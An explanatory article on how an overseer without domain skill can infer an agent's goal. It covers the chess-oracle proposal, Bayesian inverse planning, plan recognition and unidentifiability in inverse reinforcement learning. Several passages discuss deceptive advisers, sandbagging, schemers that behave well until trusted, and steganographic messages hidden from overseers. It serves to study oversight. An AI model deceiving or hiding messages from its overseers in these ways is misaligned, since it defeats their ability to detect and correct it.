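# Telling which goal an agent pursues without being able to do its task

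## What does it mean to tell an agent's goal without being able to do its task?

Goal attribution means concluding from evidence that an agent pursues one goal rather than another. People do this constantly, mostly without noticing, as when a driver brakes after seeing a pedestrian glance at the traffic and step toward the curb. Philosophers, psychologists, economists and computer scientists have all studied how people reach such conclusions and when the conclusions hold. The question now matters in practice to AI developers, who let AI systems work for long stretches on tasks that few people could do. A developer may know exactly what they want from such a system and still be unable to do its work or check its individual steps. Researchers disagree about whether that developer can still infer the system's goal from its behavior.

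### Goals, behavior and skill

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a mouse, a chess program, or a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text) that operates a computer. Its behavior is whatever an outsider can record, including its actions, its messages and the outcomes, but not activity inside a brain or neural network. The overseer is the person or AI system that watches and judges the agent. Domain skill is the ability to do the agent's task or judge its individual steps.

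"Goal" is harder to define. One approach in computer science uses prediction. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines a definition of this kind by MacDermott and colleagues. It uses a utility function, which scores outcomes by how much the agent values them. A decision is directed toward a utility function to the extent that the hypothesis "this decision maximizes that function" predicts the decision well. The standard example is a mouse in a maze with a piece of cheese. The hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese predicts its turns if it keeps turning toward the cheese, but doesn't help predict them if it wanders at random.

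Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can measure goals objectively in this way. If the maze has no cheese, every route is equally good, so aimless wandering fits the pursuit of cheese perfectly. It is also unclear whether the mouse wants a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. They think a score for goal-directedness describes only how well a formal model fits the system. Their objection is strongest when the overseer has to name a goal without a list of candidates. It matters less when the overseer is choosing from a short list of goals that call for different actions. For example, an employer who wonders whether the accountant is keeping the books or stealing does not have to decide how precisely to describe honesty.

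### The chess oracle

In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) proposed an experiment with two candidate goals. A weak chess player faces an opponent of about equal strength. Before every move, the player gets a message from an oracle, a program that plays far better than either player but can only give advice. A random draw at the start determines whether the oracle's goal is for the player to win or to lose. The player knows the odds but not the result, and the odds are poor enough that always ignoring the oracle would be better than always obeying it.

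Miller and colleagues planned to train the player, the opponent and both kinds of oracle as AI systems, using the self-play method behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program that learned chess from the rules alone. People could later replace the AI player. The player would commit to a move before hearing the oracle, then keep it or switch to a suggested one, so the researchers could see whether the advice made a difference. They also wanted to know how unlikely a friendly oracle had to be before a well-trained player ignored all advice. A player that stopped listening whenever the chance fell below 40 percent would be less encouraging for people who hope to use advice from superhuman AI than one that stopped only below 20 percent. Miller and colleagues reported no games, though other researchers have since staged games with honest and deceptive advisers.

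The hostile oracle has to steer toward positions where a move looks good but turns out badly a few moves later, because the player would stop listening if it recommended obvious blunders. It may offer strong moves first to win trust, but this risks giving the player a position good enough to win without further help. Studies of computer-solved endgames have found that perfect play sometimes looks bizarre to people, so the friendly oracle may need to recommend moves that look strong as well as being strong. It also can't prove its loyalty by what it says, because a hostile oracle could say the same things.

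### Was the work good, could it have been better, and what was it for?

Suppose the oracle recommends giving up a rook, and the player, who is the overseer here, obeys and loses thirty moves later. The player can ask whether the advice was good, whether the oracle was able to do better, and what the oracle was trying to achieve. The advice may have been good, since even a brilliant sacrifice does little for someone who cannot follow it up. A friendly oracle might also have misread the position, or misread the player and chosen a line too difficult for them. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others, because an enemy may give good advice to build trust and a friend may give bad advice because it can do no better.

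Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, describe the same trouble with AI agents and find no established way to attribute goals to them reliably. An agent may fail repeatedly because its ability is limited rather than because it lacks the goal. An agent with the wrong goal may also behave well, or fail a test on purpose (known as sandbagging), when that serves its ends.

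In their experiment, a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, walked across a grid of squares to a target. A search algorithm gave them the best route, so they could grade every step exactly, which the chess player cannot do. The model made more errors on larger grids and on grids with more walls, as one would expect if its ability were limited. Then they placed a key in a grid that had no door to unlock. The model picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and of the few steps that strayed from the best route, 75 percent went toward the key. Random stray steps would go toward it roughly half the time, so the preference is moderate. The model may have had a second goal, or a habit picked up from texts about games in which keys matter. The researchers could tell from the grades that the model had erred, but not which of these was the cause.

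### What an overseer without skill may be missing

An overseer can lack domain skill in several ways, and evidence about one kind of unskilled overseer may not apply to another. We distinguish four conditions, though these categories are provisional, not an established taxonomy.

- The overseer cannot perform the task. A weak player would never have found the oracle's move, but may see its point once it is on the board, much as a reader can judge a novel they could not have written.
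- The overseer cannot judge single steps. Even with the move in front of them, the player has no idea whether it helps. They can still see who wins.
- The overseer has never watched the task done. Someone who learned chess from a rulebook this morning may be able to work out what a move threatens, but has no sense of what players normally do, so a strange move does not strike them as strange.
- The overseer does not know the rules. They cannot tell a legal move from an illegal one, or a win from a draw, unless somebody tells them.

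These conditions do not always occur together. A tournament arbiter knows the rules thoroughly and has watched thousands of games, but may still play badly.

Miller and colleagues consider a player who cannot evaluate advice, and replace chess with a simpler game. One of *N* doors hides a prize, the oracle knows which, and the player may open one door. If the oracle is friendly with probability *p*, a player who follows its advice wins with probability *p*, since a friendly oracle names the right door and a hostile one never does. A player who picks at random wins with probability 1/*N*, so following the advice is better whenever *p* is greater than 1/*N*. With ten doors, the player should follow the advice even if the oracle is 85 percent likely to be hostile. The player has worked out what to do without learning anything about the oracle's goal, and still believes that it is probably an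 enemy. Similarly, a player in a nearly lost chess position may have reason to follow advice they can't trust, because bad advice can do little further harm. An overseer's successful use of an agent's work therefore doesn't show that the overseer understands its motives.

In another of their games, the player does learn the oracle's goal, again without any skill. There are many doors, one with a great prize, one with a small prize, and the rest with nothing. The player opens two, and the oracle suggests a door before each choice. If friendly oracles are not too rare, a friendly oracle names the door with the great prize first, and the player opens it. A hostile oracle won't do the same, because any trust it gained would be worth less to it than keeping the great prize from the player. So a player who finds the great prize knows that the oracle is friendly. Game theorists call this a separating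 equilibrium because the two types act differently, which lets an observer tell them apart.

Suppose one door also has a trap that goes off only if the player opens that door second, and the player loses far more from the trap than the great prize is worth. The hostile oracle will now give up the great prize to be believed on the next move, so the separation is replaced by a pooling equilibrium, in which both types look alike. The player is equally skilled in both games, but the trap gives the hostile oracle more to gain later from being trusted now.

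### Is a motive easier to judge than the work?

The hope is that an overseer can judge an agent's motives separately from its competence. Under one definition used in AI safety research, an AI system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Such a system can misunderstand an instruction or overlook a side effect and still be aligned. More knowledge would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. People do seem to judge one another's motives separately from their competence. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he can be quite confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had the chance. Presumably Carlsmith would be just as confident if his friend worked in a field Carlsmith knew nothing about.

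But even if motive and competence are different, an overseer may be able to infer them only from the same actions. An overseer who cannot make sense of those actions would then learn about neither.

One worry is that catching deception or manipulation takes at least as much ability as the agent has. It grew out of what the AI researcher Paul Christiano called the informed oversight problem, which is how to train a system so that its overseer can accurately assess what it does. Taylor et al. (2016) illustrate the problem with a system that writes novels. The system may be much less intelligent than its human overseer and still plagiarize successfully, by rewording an existing book enough to defeat a text search. The overseer would easily spot the plagiarism by comparing the two books, but doesn't know which book was copied. As Christiano had pointed out, some bad actions are easier to carry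 out than to detect, so an overseer can miss them even when it is more intelligent than the agent.

Taylor et al. give a starker example, in which a system draws pictures of cats and hides encrypted messages in their finest details. An overseer without the key cannot distinguish these pictures from ones without messages, however intelligent it is. *Informed oversight*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, considers letting the overseer see the agent's thoughts, so that it can use all the agent's information to score an action. This would work only if the overseer understood something about how the agent thinks.

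The plagiarism case is mainly about the quality of the work. An overseer who catches only one plagiarized novel in ten misjudges the other nine, but that one may be enough to show what the system was doing, especially if the rewording served no purpose except to hide the source. Judging a goal can therefore require fewer successes than judging every piece of work. This doesn't help with the hidden messages, because no picture ever reveals that the system is sending them.

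Carlsmith is concerned with how accurate oversight has to be. An AI system may take many complicated actions in a field its overseers barely understand, and if they reward lies or cheating they failed to notice, they may be training it to lie and cheat. Other AI systems can help the overseers, and checking work is often easier than producing it, but Carlsmith doubts that this is always enough. He asks whether a giant team of average crowd workers could figure out how to evaluate research in string theory.

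Carlsmith considers mistakes about the quality of a system's work more forgivable than mistakes about what the system is after. A system rewarded for cheating on a task will not necessarily go on to seek power or kill people, though he considers the question open. He sees much less room for error when a system behaves well in order to mislead its overseers about what it would do with real power. If it is good enough at this, it acts just as a trustworthy system would, so it is hard to expose by observing its behavior alone.

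Ajeya Cotra illustrates the problem with an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Among the applicants, Saints want to help, Sycophants want to please the child in the short term or satisfy the letter of the instructions, and Schemers want the company for themselves. The child could ask each candidate for a strategy, but can't tell a sound one from one that only sounds good. Choosing the candidate who decides most like an eight-year-old would ruin the company. The child could also give each candidate a trial period and compare results, but a Schemer would behave perfectly until the job was secure.

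Cotra grants that the analogy is imperfect. It is strong partly because the child cannot run a company or judge a business decision, has presumably never watched anyone make one, and does not know the rules of corporate life. The chess player, by contrast, knows what counts as winning and finds out within hours who won. Cotra also rules out résumés, reference checks and help from any trusted adult. Those restrictions matter as much as the child's age, since a former employer could describe how a candidate behaved when there was no trillion-dollar company to win.

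## How is a goal inferred from actions, and where does the observer's skill enter?

Most formal work on goal attribution begins with planning, in which an agent has a goal and looks for actions that would achieve it. An observer works backward from the actions to a goal that would have made them sensible to plan, which researchers call inverse planning. To do this, the observer combines prior beliefs about the goal with evidence from the actions. Skill at the task matters mainly for interpreting the actions.

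### Planning in reverse

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability the observer gave the goal before seeing any actions. P(actions | goal) is the likelihood, or how probable the actions would be if the agent had that goal. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies prior by likelihood for each candidate goal, then rescales the results to add up to one. With only two candidates, odds are easier to work with. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the two likelihoods.

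To get the likelihood, the observer needs a theory of how someone with a given goal would act. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, assume that agents usually choose good actions but sometimes make mistakes:

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β Q_g(s, a))

The current situation is *s*, an available action is *a*, and the goal is *g*. Q_g(s, a) is the value of taking *a* in *s* for someone who wants *g*, meaning how good a position the action leaves them in, minus the action's cost. In a maze, Q is roughly minus the distance left to walk. The exponential function, exp, makes these values positive so that the observer can rescale them into probabilities. β describes how reliably the agent picks the better action. When β is zero, the agent chooses at random, and when β is very high, it almost always chooses the best action. Some later work, such as *Adaptive Social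 Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), puts a minus sign before β because it uses Q for the cost of reaching the goal instead of the value.

Suppose a mouse stands at a fork where turning left leaves it three steps from some cheese and turning right leaves it five. If β is 1, a mouse that wants the cheese turns left with probability 0.88. A mouse that wants water, which is four steps away on either side, turns left half the time. One left turn multiplies the odds that the mouse wants cheese rather than water by about 1.8. If the mouse is careless and β is only 0.1, the same turn multiplies them by 1.1. For a longer walk, the observer multiplies the probabilities of the separate steps.

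### Do people infer goals this way?

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compared this calculation with human judgments. They showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. In each animation, the dot represented an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals. The animation paused partway through, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

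Every maze had a wall, sometimes with a gap in it, so the researchers could change what people could infer from a path without changing the path. When an alien walked around a solid wall, people considered A and B about equally likely to be its goal, because the shortest route to either led that way. When the wall had a gap that would have been a shortcut to B and the alien still walked around it, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, so they were taking into account a route the alien had not used.

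In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien was pursuing at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched an alien make several trips and then predicted its route from a new starting point. Some aliens kept passing through the same unmarked spot, as a person might keep stopping at a shop on the way home.

The researchers compared three versions of inverse planning with the rule of thumb that the agent wants whatever it last moved toward. The table gives the correlation of each with people's judgments, where 1 is a perfect match.

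| Assumption about the agent | Goal during the walk | Goal at an earlier point | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Its goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| It may make a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| It wants what it last moved toward | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best fits are very close, though no single version is best in every case. The researchers tuned β and the other settings to the judgments they were predicting, using cross-validation to guard against overfitting. The rule of thumb does surprisingly well in the first two experiments. An observer could apply it without planning any routes, so some goal attribution may need very little skill. The rule fails when the latest step fits two goals equally well and the evidence that distinguishes them lies earlier in the path, or when the observer has to predict what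 the agent will do somewhere else.

However, all of the participants were skilled at the task, since anyone can see the shortest way around a wall. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may have evolved to move through space and interpret others' movements almost as well as possible. The experiments are therefore good evidence only about observers who could easily do the agent's task themselves.

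### Comparing the costs of plans

Computer scientists arrived at a similar method in a different way. Programs for plan recognition, which work out what an agent is doing from some of its actions, had mostly relied on libraries of known plans. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) introduced a method that needs no library, only a description of the possible actions and a list of candidate goals. It uses planning software to test each goal, and keeps the goal if at least one of the best possible plans for it contains the observed actions in the observed order.

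In one example, an agent rearranges six lettered blocks into a tower that spells YEAR, YEAST or TRAY. Each word takes at least 14 moves. The observer sees the agent take T off A, later take R off E, and later still pick T up from the table. A plan with these three actions can still spell TRAY in 14 moves, but the other two words would take longer, so TRAY is the only goal left.

This test is unforgiving, because a single wasted step can eliminate every goal, including the right one. A year later, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced it with a probability. For each goal G, a planner finds the cheapest plan that contains the observed actions O and the cheapest plan that does not. The difference between the two costs gives the likelihood:

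P(O | G) / P(not O | G) = exp(−β × [cost of G with O − cost of G without O])

A goal becomes more probable if the agent could hardly have reached it without the observed actions, and improbable if those actions would be a long detour on the way to it. An agent's first step straight ahead therefore favors a goal directly in front of it over goals to either side. A shortest route to any of the three goals may begin with that step, but only the goal in front requires it.

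The researchers illustrate the method with an agent that wanders across a grid with six possible destinations, A to F. It reaches E by a path that is not the shortest to any of the six, so the 2009 method would have rejected them all. A straight step has length 1 and a diagonal step about 1.4. After six steps, the shortest route to A that includes the observed steps has length 11.2, approximately, and the shortest that does not has length 8.1, a difference of about 3.2. For C the difference is only 0.8. If β is 1 and all goals were equally probable at the start, C is now about seven and a half times as probable as A. After 11 steps, only E is still likely.

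The formula is approximate because it considers only the best plan of each kind. Suppose four plans for a goal are equally good and one of them contains the observed action. An agent that chose among them at random would take that action a quarter of the time, but the formula gives it a probability of one half.

### Where skill enters

An observer may not need any domain skill to have a good prior. Carlsmith's confidence in his best friend, for example, comes from knowing the friend. The likelihood is harder, because the observer has to say how probable a move is for an agent with a particular goal. This requires Q_g, and the observer has to plan the task to know how well the move serves that goal compared with the alternatives.

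The observer also has to plan the task again for every candidate goal. A chess player judging whether an adviser is friendly must know both which moves would help and which moves a clever saboteur would recommend. Ramírez and Geffner's method requires two plans for each candidate, so 20 goals require solving 40 planning problems.

Even a simple inference can depend on knowing the alternatives. Baker and colleagues describe an experiment by the psychologist György Gergely and others, in which infants watched an adult switch on a light-box by pressing it with her forehead. A week later, most of the infants who had seen her do this with her hands free used their heads too, as if that had been part of the goal. Most of those who had seen her holding a blanket around herself just used their hands. The infants seem to have known that hands are the easier way to press something, and an observer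 who didn't know that would have seen nothing odd in either scene.

An observer who can't work out Q_g, and admits they can't tell which moves are good, will consider each move equally probable under either goal. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so no number of moves changes their belief. An observer who trusts their own poor judgment may do worse, growing more and more confident of the wrong answer, because a brilliant sacrifice looks like sabotage to a weak player and a well-laid trap looks like help.

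Ramírez and Geffner happened to measure something close to this when they ran their method with planners of different quality. One planner always found an optimal plan, and another stopped at the first plan it found. In one task, the agent spelled one of 20 candidate words with blocks. When the observer saw only a tenth of the agent's actions, the method with the optimal planner shortlisted six words on average and always included the right one. With the other planner, it shortlisted only one or two words and never included the right one. When the observer saw every action, the shortlist still included the right word every time with the optimal planner, and 73 percent of the time with the other.

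The careful planner took between 20 and 35 minutes per problem, while the hasty one took less than a minute. In other tasks the difference in accuracy was small or absent. Both planners always identified the goal of an intruder attacking computer servers, even from few observed actions. These are averages over just 15 problems each, and even the hasty planner had all the rules and could complete the task, so it was more like a mediocre player than a novice. Still, the results suggest that lacking skill reduces accuracy much more in some tasks than in others, presumably most where the candidate goals share most of their early steps.

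### Planning no further ahead than the agent

In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) argue that computing the best plan for every possible goal in advance is infeasible in all but the simplest problems. People instead plan a few steps, act, and then plan again from wherever they are. The researchers therefore assume an agent that considers a limited number of possible situations, picks a promising one, carries out the partial plan that leads there, and then repeats.

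MIT CSAIL's *Building machines that better understand human goals* describes an algorithm that starts with a pool of guesses about the agent's goal and partial plan. As the agent acts, guesses that predicted different actions lose weight. The algorithm plans further ahead for a guess only when the agent reaches the end of the plan or does something that isn't in it. The article compares this to working out what a friend is cooking. Once the friend has made dough, only baked goods are left, so an observer can consider what might come next, such as slicing apples or fetching pecans, without thinking through every recipe.

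Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the algorithm with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which works out in advance what an agent with each goal would do in each situation. The table shows how often each method ranked the right goal first after three quarters of the agent's actions, and its average computing time per action.

| Task | Candidate goals | Right goal first: plan search | Right goal first: inverse reinforcement learning | Seconds per action: plan search | Seconds per action: inverse reinforcement learning |
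|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Maze with doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 0.9 | 154 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 4.2 | 64 |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 28 | 1,069 |

The older method did better than the new algorithm on the taxi task, which has only 125 possible situations. In the maze and the server task it did no better than guessing, because there were too many situations to finish the calculation. When the researchers specified in advance which situations would come up, it got 80 percent right in the maze, 96 percent with the blocks and 100 percent with the servers, slightly better than the new algorithm. Most of the new algorithm's advantage therefore seems to come from skipping situations that never arise.

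The new algorithm came closer to human judgment than the older one. In a pilot study, eight people judged an agent's goal in ten walks through the maze, several of which went wrong. The new algorithm's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with their judgments, compared with 0.51 for the older algorithm, even though the older one had advance information. In one walk, the agent uses its only key on the first door toward a blue gem and gets stuck because it needs two more keys. The new algorithm still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem. Ramírez and Geffner's method cannot handle such cases because it assumes that an agent can always reach its goal.

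The algorithm also worked fairly well on people, although it had no exact model of how they plan. In data from five people, it ranked the right goal first in 79 percent of cases in the maze and 73 percent with the blocks. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) uses it to make a simulated observer's goal inferences as the observer decides whether to watch others or explore alone.

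Vikash Mansinghka, one of the researchers, told MIT CSAIL that to infer someone's goals "you don't need to think further ahead than they do." An observer who is about as capable as the agent, or more so, doesn't need to know the perfect plan, only the kind of plan the agent might have made. But this helps little when the agent thinks much further ahead than its overseer. If the agent looks thirty moves ahead and the overseer three, the overseer's guesses may not include anything like the agent's actual plan.

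### Landmarks and examples

Another way to save effort is to look for what an agent must do to reach a goal. In planning research, a landmark is a fact that must become true at some point in every plan for a goal, or an action that every such plan must include. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) scores each candidate goal by how many of its landmarks the agent has already reached. A landmark that belongs to only one candidate counts in full, and one shared by three candidates counts a third as much.

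In their example, the candidate words are RED, BED and SAD. After the observer sees the agent take E off A and put it on D, RED scores 0.58, SAD 0.44 and BED 0.42. The researchers prove that if the observer sees a whole successful plan, no wrong goal can score higher than the right one. The method finds the landmarks once, at the start, and doesn't need to run a planner repeatedly. In their experiments it was much faster than earlier methods and about as accurate, or more so. *Landmark-Based Plan Recognition* (Pereira and Meneguzzi, 2016) had already reported a tenfold gain in speed.

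People who can't do a task often know some of its landmarks. Someone who has never baked, for example, knows that a cake has to go into an oven. This knowledge helps an overseer tell apart goals that have different landmarks, such as baking a cake and making a salad. It helps much less against an agent that does the job while also pursuing something else. An accountant who steals still has to file the accounts, and a chess adviser who wants the player to lose can recommend the same openings as one who wants the player to win.

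An observer can also infer a goal from examples instead of by planning. *GRAIL* (2026) describes a program that learns how agents with each goal behave by imitating recorded behavior, then checks which learned pattern best fits a new agent. Unlike methods that assume a near-perfect planner, it can allow for consistently biased agents, because the examples include those biases. A person could do something similar by watching many people do a task without learning to do it. They would need examples for every candidate goal, though, and recordings of skilled sabotage correctly labeled as sabotage may be hard to find.

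### Predicting the outcome instead of the moves

An observer can also ignore the individual actions and look only at the outcome. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the chess computer a standard example in *Intentional Systems* (1971). Someone could in principle predict its moves from the physics of its circuits or the design of its program, but both are too complicated in practice, even for the people who built it. The best hope is to treat the computer as a rational player and ask which move would be best, given the rules and the aim of winning. Dennett called this the intentional stance.

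The intentional stance relies on the same idea as inverse planning, but it predicts actions from goals instead of inferring goals from actions. It demands the same skill, so a weak chess player who asks which move would be best will often get the answer wrong. Dennett later pointed out that the stance can be useful even when it doesn't single out one move, because it can rule out most moves. For example, a beginner can't predict a grandmaster's opening but can be fairly sure that the grandmaster will take an undefended queen.

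Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, took this further in his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*. He imagines Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, and would predict the same move for either of them in any given position. For him, believing that Kasparov is the better player means expecting Kasparov's moves to lead to a win, without knowing what those moves will be.

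Yudkowsky takes Kasparov's goal for granted and predicts the outcome. An overseer who wants to learn an agent's goal must instead infer it from the outcome, replacing P(actions | goal) in Bayes' rule with P(outcome | goal). The overseer then doesn't need to be able to plan the task, but does need to recognize the outcome and know how capable the agent is. If Kasparov advises a player who then loses to a beginner, the overseer can reasonably suspect that he wanted the player to lose. If the adviser were another beginner, the same loss would be almost no evidence of that. Evidence from outcomes also arrives slowly, because even a long game with hundreds of decisions has only one result.

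### When the observer and the agent have different concepts

The observer and the agent may disagree about which plan is best, but they may also understand the situation in different terms. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes everyone knows what a bike lane is might conclude the person wants to be hit by a bicycle. More likely, the person hasn't noticed the lane.

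In a longer example, Alice wants coffee. She much prefers a bakery in an enclosed courtyard to the fast food restaurant outside, but the only way into the courtyard is through a building, and she doesn't know the building is unlocked. She goes to the restaurant, and an observer who knows the building is unlocked infers that she likes fast food.

The researchers turned this into a set of mazes with shortcuts that some simulated walkers understood and others took for walls. They compared an ordinary inference program, which assumed that every walker understood the shortcuts, with one that inferred the walker's goal and understanding together. The two did about equally well when the walker understood the shortcuts. When the walker didn't, and could reach its preferred goal in only one of three mazes, the ordinary program inferred with high confidence that it preferred the other goal, while the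 second program identified the right one. A hundred people who watched the same walks reasoned much more like the second program. The researchers also give an upper bound on how badly such a mistake can mislead the observer, which rises with the difference between the observer's model of the world and the agent's understanding of it.

In these cases the agent lacks a concept that the observer has, whereas an overseer without domain skill lacks concepts that the agent has. In chess, for example, a player is in zugzwang when any move would harm their position. A strong player may shuffle the king back and forth to put the opponent in zugzwang, but an observer without the concept sees only aimless moves or stalling.

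The mathematics is the same whether the observer knows more or less than the agent, because in both cases the observer is working out Q_g for a different world from the one in which the agent is planning. But the remedy depends on which of them knows more. An observer who knows about the unlocked building can imagine not knowing about it, but one who has never heard of zugzwang cannot add it to their picture of the agent.

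Persiani and Hellström, in *Inference of the Intentions of Unknown Agents in a Theory of Mind Setting*, consider an observer that can't know the agent's concepts and has only its own. Their program generates many possible descriptions of the agent, each with its own beliefs and goal, and favors those in which the observed actions are an efficient way to reach the goal. Across nine standard planning tasks, it picked the right goal out of four in 93 or 94 percent of cases. The test was easier than the problem they describe because the program had the correct list of actions open to the agent, although its picture of the agent's beliefs was distorted. The researchers expect the method to work better the more the observer's existing models resemble the agent.

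More recent methods can express a wider range of goals. Most inverse planning assumes a short or simple list of possible goals. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) instead describes a robot that writes small programs to represent what a demonstrator might be trying to do, including the order of the steps. The robot can consider goals that nobody listed in advance, but it must build them from objects and relations it can already represent.

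### A chess adviser in numbers

Suppose a player receives advice on every move, as in the chess oracle proposal, and at first thinks the adviser is equally likely to be friendly or hostile. Here we use invented numbers to compare what a skilled observer and a novice would learn from watching.

The skilled observer can recognize blunders. A friendly adviser recommends a blunder on 2 percent of moves, and a hostile one on 10 percent, since it would be caught too quickly if it did so more often. Each blunder is therefore five times as probable from a hostile adviser (0.10/0.02), while each sound move is about 0.92 times as probable (0.90/0.98). In one game of 40 moves, the observer counts 4 blunders:

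(0.10/0.02)⁴ × (0.90/0.98)³⁶ ≈ 29

After a single game, the odds are about 29 to 1 that the adviser is hostile. An observer who counted only the blunders and ignored the sound moves would put the odds at 625 to 1.

The novice can't tell a blunder from a brilliant move and sees only who wins. Suppose a player loses 30 percent of games with a friendly adviser and 80 percent with a hostile one, and that there are no draws. Each loss then multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. Three losses in a row give:

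(0.8/0.3)³ ≈ 19

After three lost games, the novice can put the odds that the adviser is hostile at about 19 to 1, without having understood any of its advice. This was a favorable case for learning, because a hostile adviser causes three straight losses only about half the time, and a single win more than cancels the evidence from one loss. On average, the novice needs about six games to gather as much evidence as the skilled observer gets from one, and the player loses about five of them.

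The novice also needs a source for the figures of 30 and 80 percent, perhaps the records of other players. If friendly advisers were so weak that their players lost 70 percent of games, three losses would give odds of only about 1.5 to 1.

Now suppose that the hostile adviser cares only about the final of a tournament and behaves exactly like a friendly adviser until then. Every earlier result is equally probable under either goal, so the goal is unidentifiable and the odds should stay even no matter how many games the novice watches before the final. But suppose the novice doesn't think of this possibility and keeps using the old figures. If the player wins 14 of 20 practice games, as we would expect with a friendly adviser, the novice will calculate odds of more than 100,000 to 1 that the adviser is friendly.

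The skilled observer learns nothing from the practice games either, because they contain no sabotage, but can still learn something during the final. If they start at even odds of sabotage and see two blunders in the first ten moves, the odds rise to about 13 to 1, and the player can finish the game without the adviser. This may not be enough if the adviser needs only one blunder, or hides it too deeply for the observer to recognize. The novice has to wait for the result, and by then the player has lost the final.

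## What can behavior not reveal to any observer?

Sometimes several goals explain everything an agent does equally well, a problem researchers call unidentifiability. For example, a grandmaster watching a chess adviser can work out which moves are good and still not know what the adviser wants. A more skilled observer would still face this problem, and more behavior of the same kind wouldn't solve it. To separate it from an observer's lack of skill, researchers usually imagine an ideal observer who knows exactly how the task works and what the agent would do in every situation.

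### Many rewards for one behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning describes a goal with a reward function, which gives each situation a number for how much the agent values being in it. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, and usually counts later rewards for less. Its policy is what it would do in each situation. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is the best possible. A reward function R belongs to the set if, for every action *a*,

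(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P_π is a table of the probabilities of moving from each situation to each other one when the agent follows its policy, and P_a is the same table for when it takes action *a* instead. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now, and I is the identity matrix. (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total reward the agent can expect from each situation onward. The condition therefore means that the agent could never gain by departing from its policy.

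Any behavior is optimal under a constant reward, such as zero everywhere, because an agent that values all situations equally has no reason to prefer one action to another. Even an agent that walks straight to the cheese every time could have such a reward. Ng and Russell suggest choosing a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This gives sensible answers, but the behavior doesn't show that they are right.

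Some of the ambiguity is harmless. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) points out that an agent that values four situations at 1, 2, 3 and 4 will always act like one that values them at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because only the units differ. The ambiguity matters more in another of the paper's examples, where an agent in a walled grid takes the shortest route to a square *x* from wherever it starts. It may care only about *x*, or it may also care somewhat about another square, *y*, and pass through it whenever that doesn't lengthen the trip. The two goals can produce the same policy in this grid, but they would lead to different behavior if someone moved the walls.

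### A rational friend and an irrational enemy

Ng and Russell assume that the agent acts perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a reward function paired with a planner, which turns the reward function into behavior and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behavior and has to infer both the reward function and the planner.

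A chess adviser is choosing among three moves. A friendly adviser values each move at the player's chance of winning, and a hostile one values it at minus that chance.

| Move | Player's chance of winning | Value to a friend | Value to an enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade queens | 70% | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| Castle | 50% | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Push a pawn | 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 |

A rational friend recommends trading queens because that move has the highest value in the friend's column. An anti-rational enemy, which always picks the move that serves its own goal worst, also recommends trading queens, because that move has the lowest value in the enemy's column. The two advisers agree in every position of every game, so no experiment with new positions could tell them apart.

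Any goal is compatible with the observed behavior, because for every reward function some planner produces that behavior. One such planner ignores the reward and takes the same actions the agent took.

By Armstrong and Mindermann's measure, an anti-rational enemy is about as simple an explanation as a rational friend. Preferring the simplest explanation therefore doesn't rule out the enemy, even if it seems far-fetched. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and adding two minus signs turns one description into the other.

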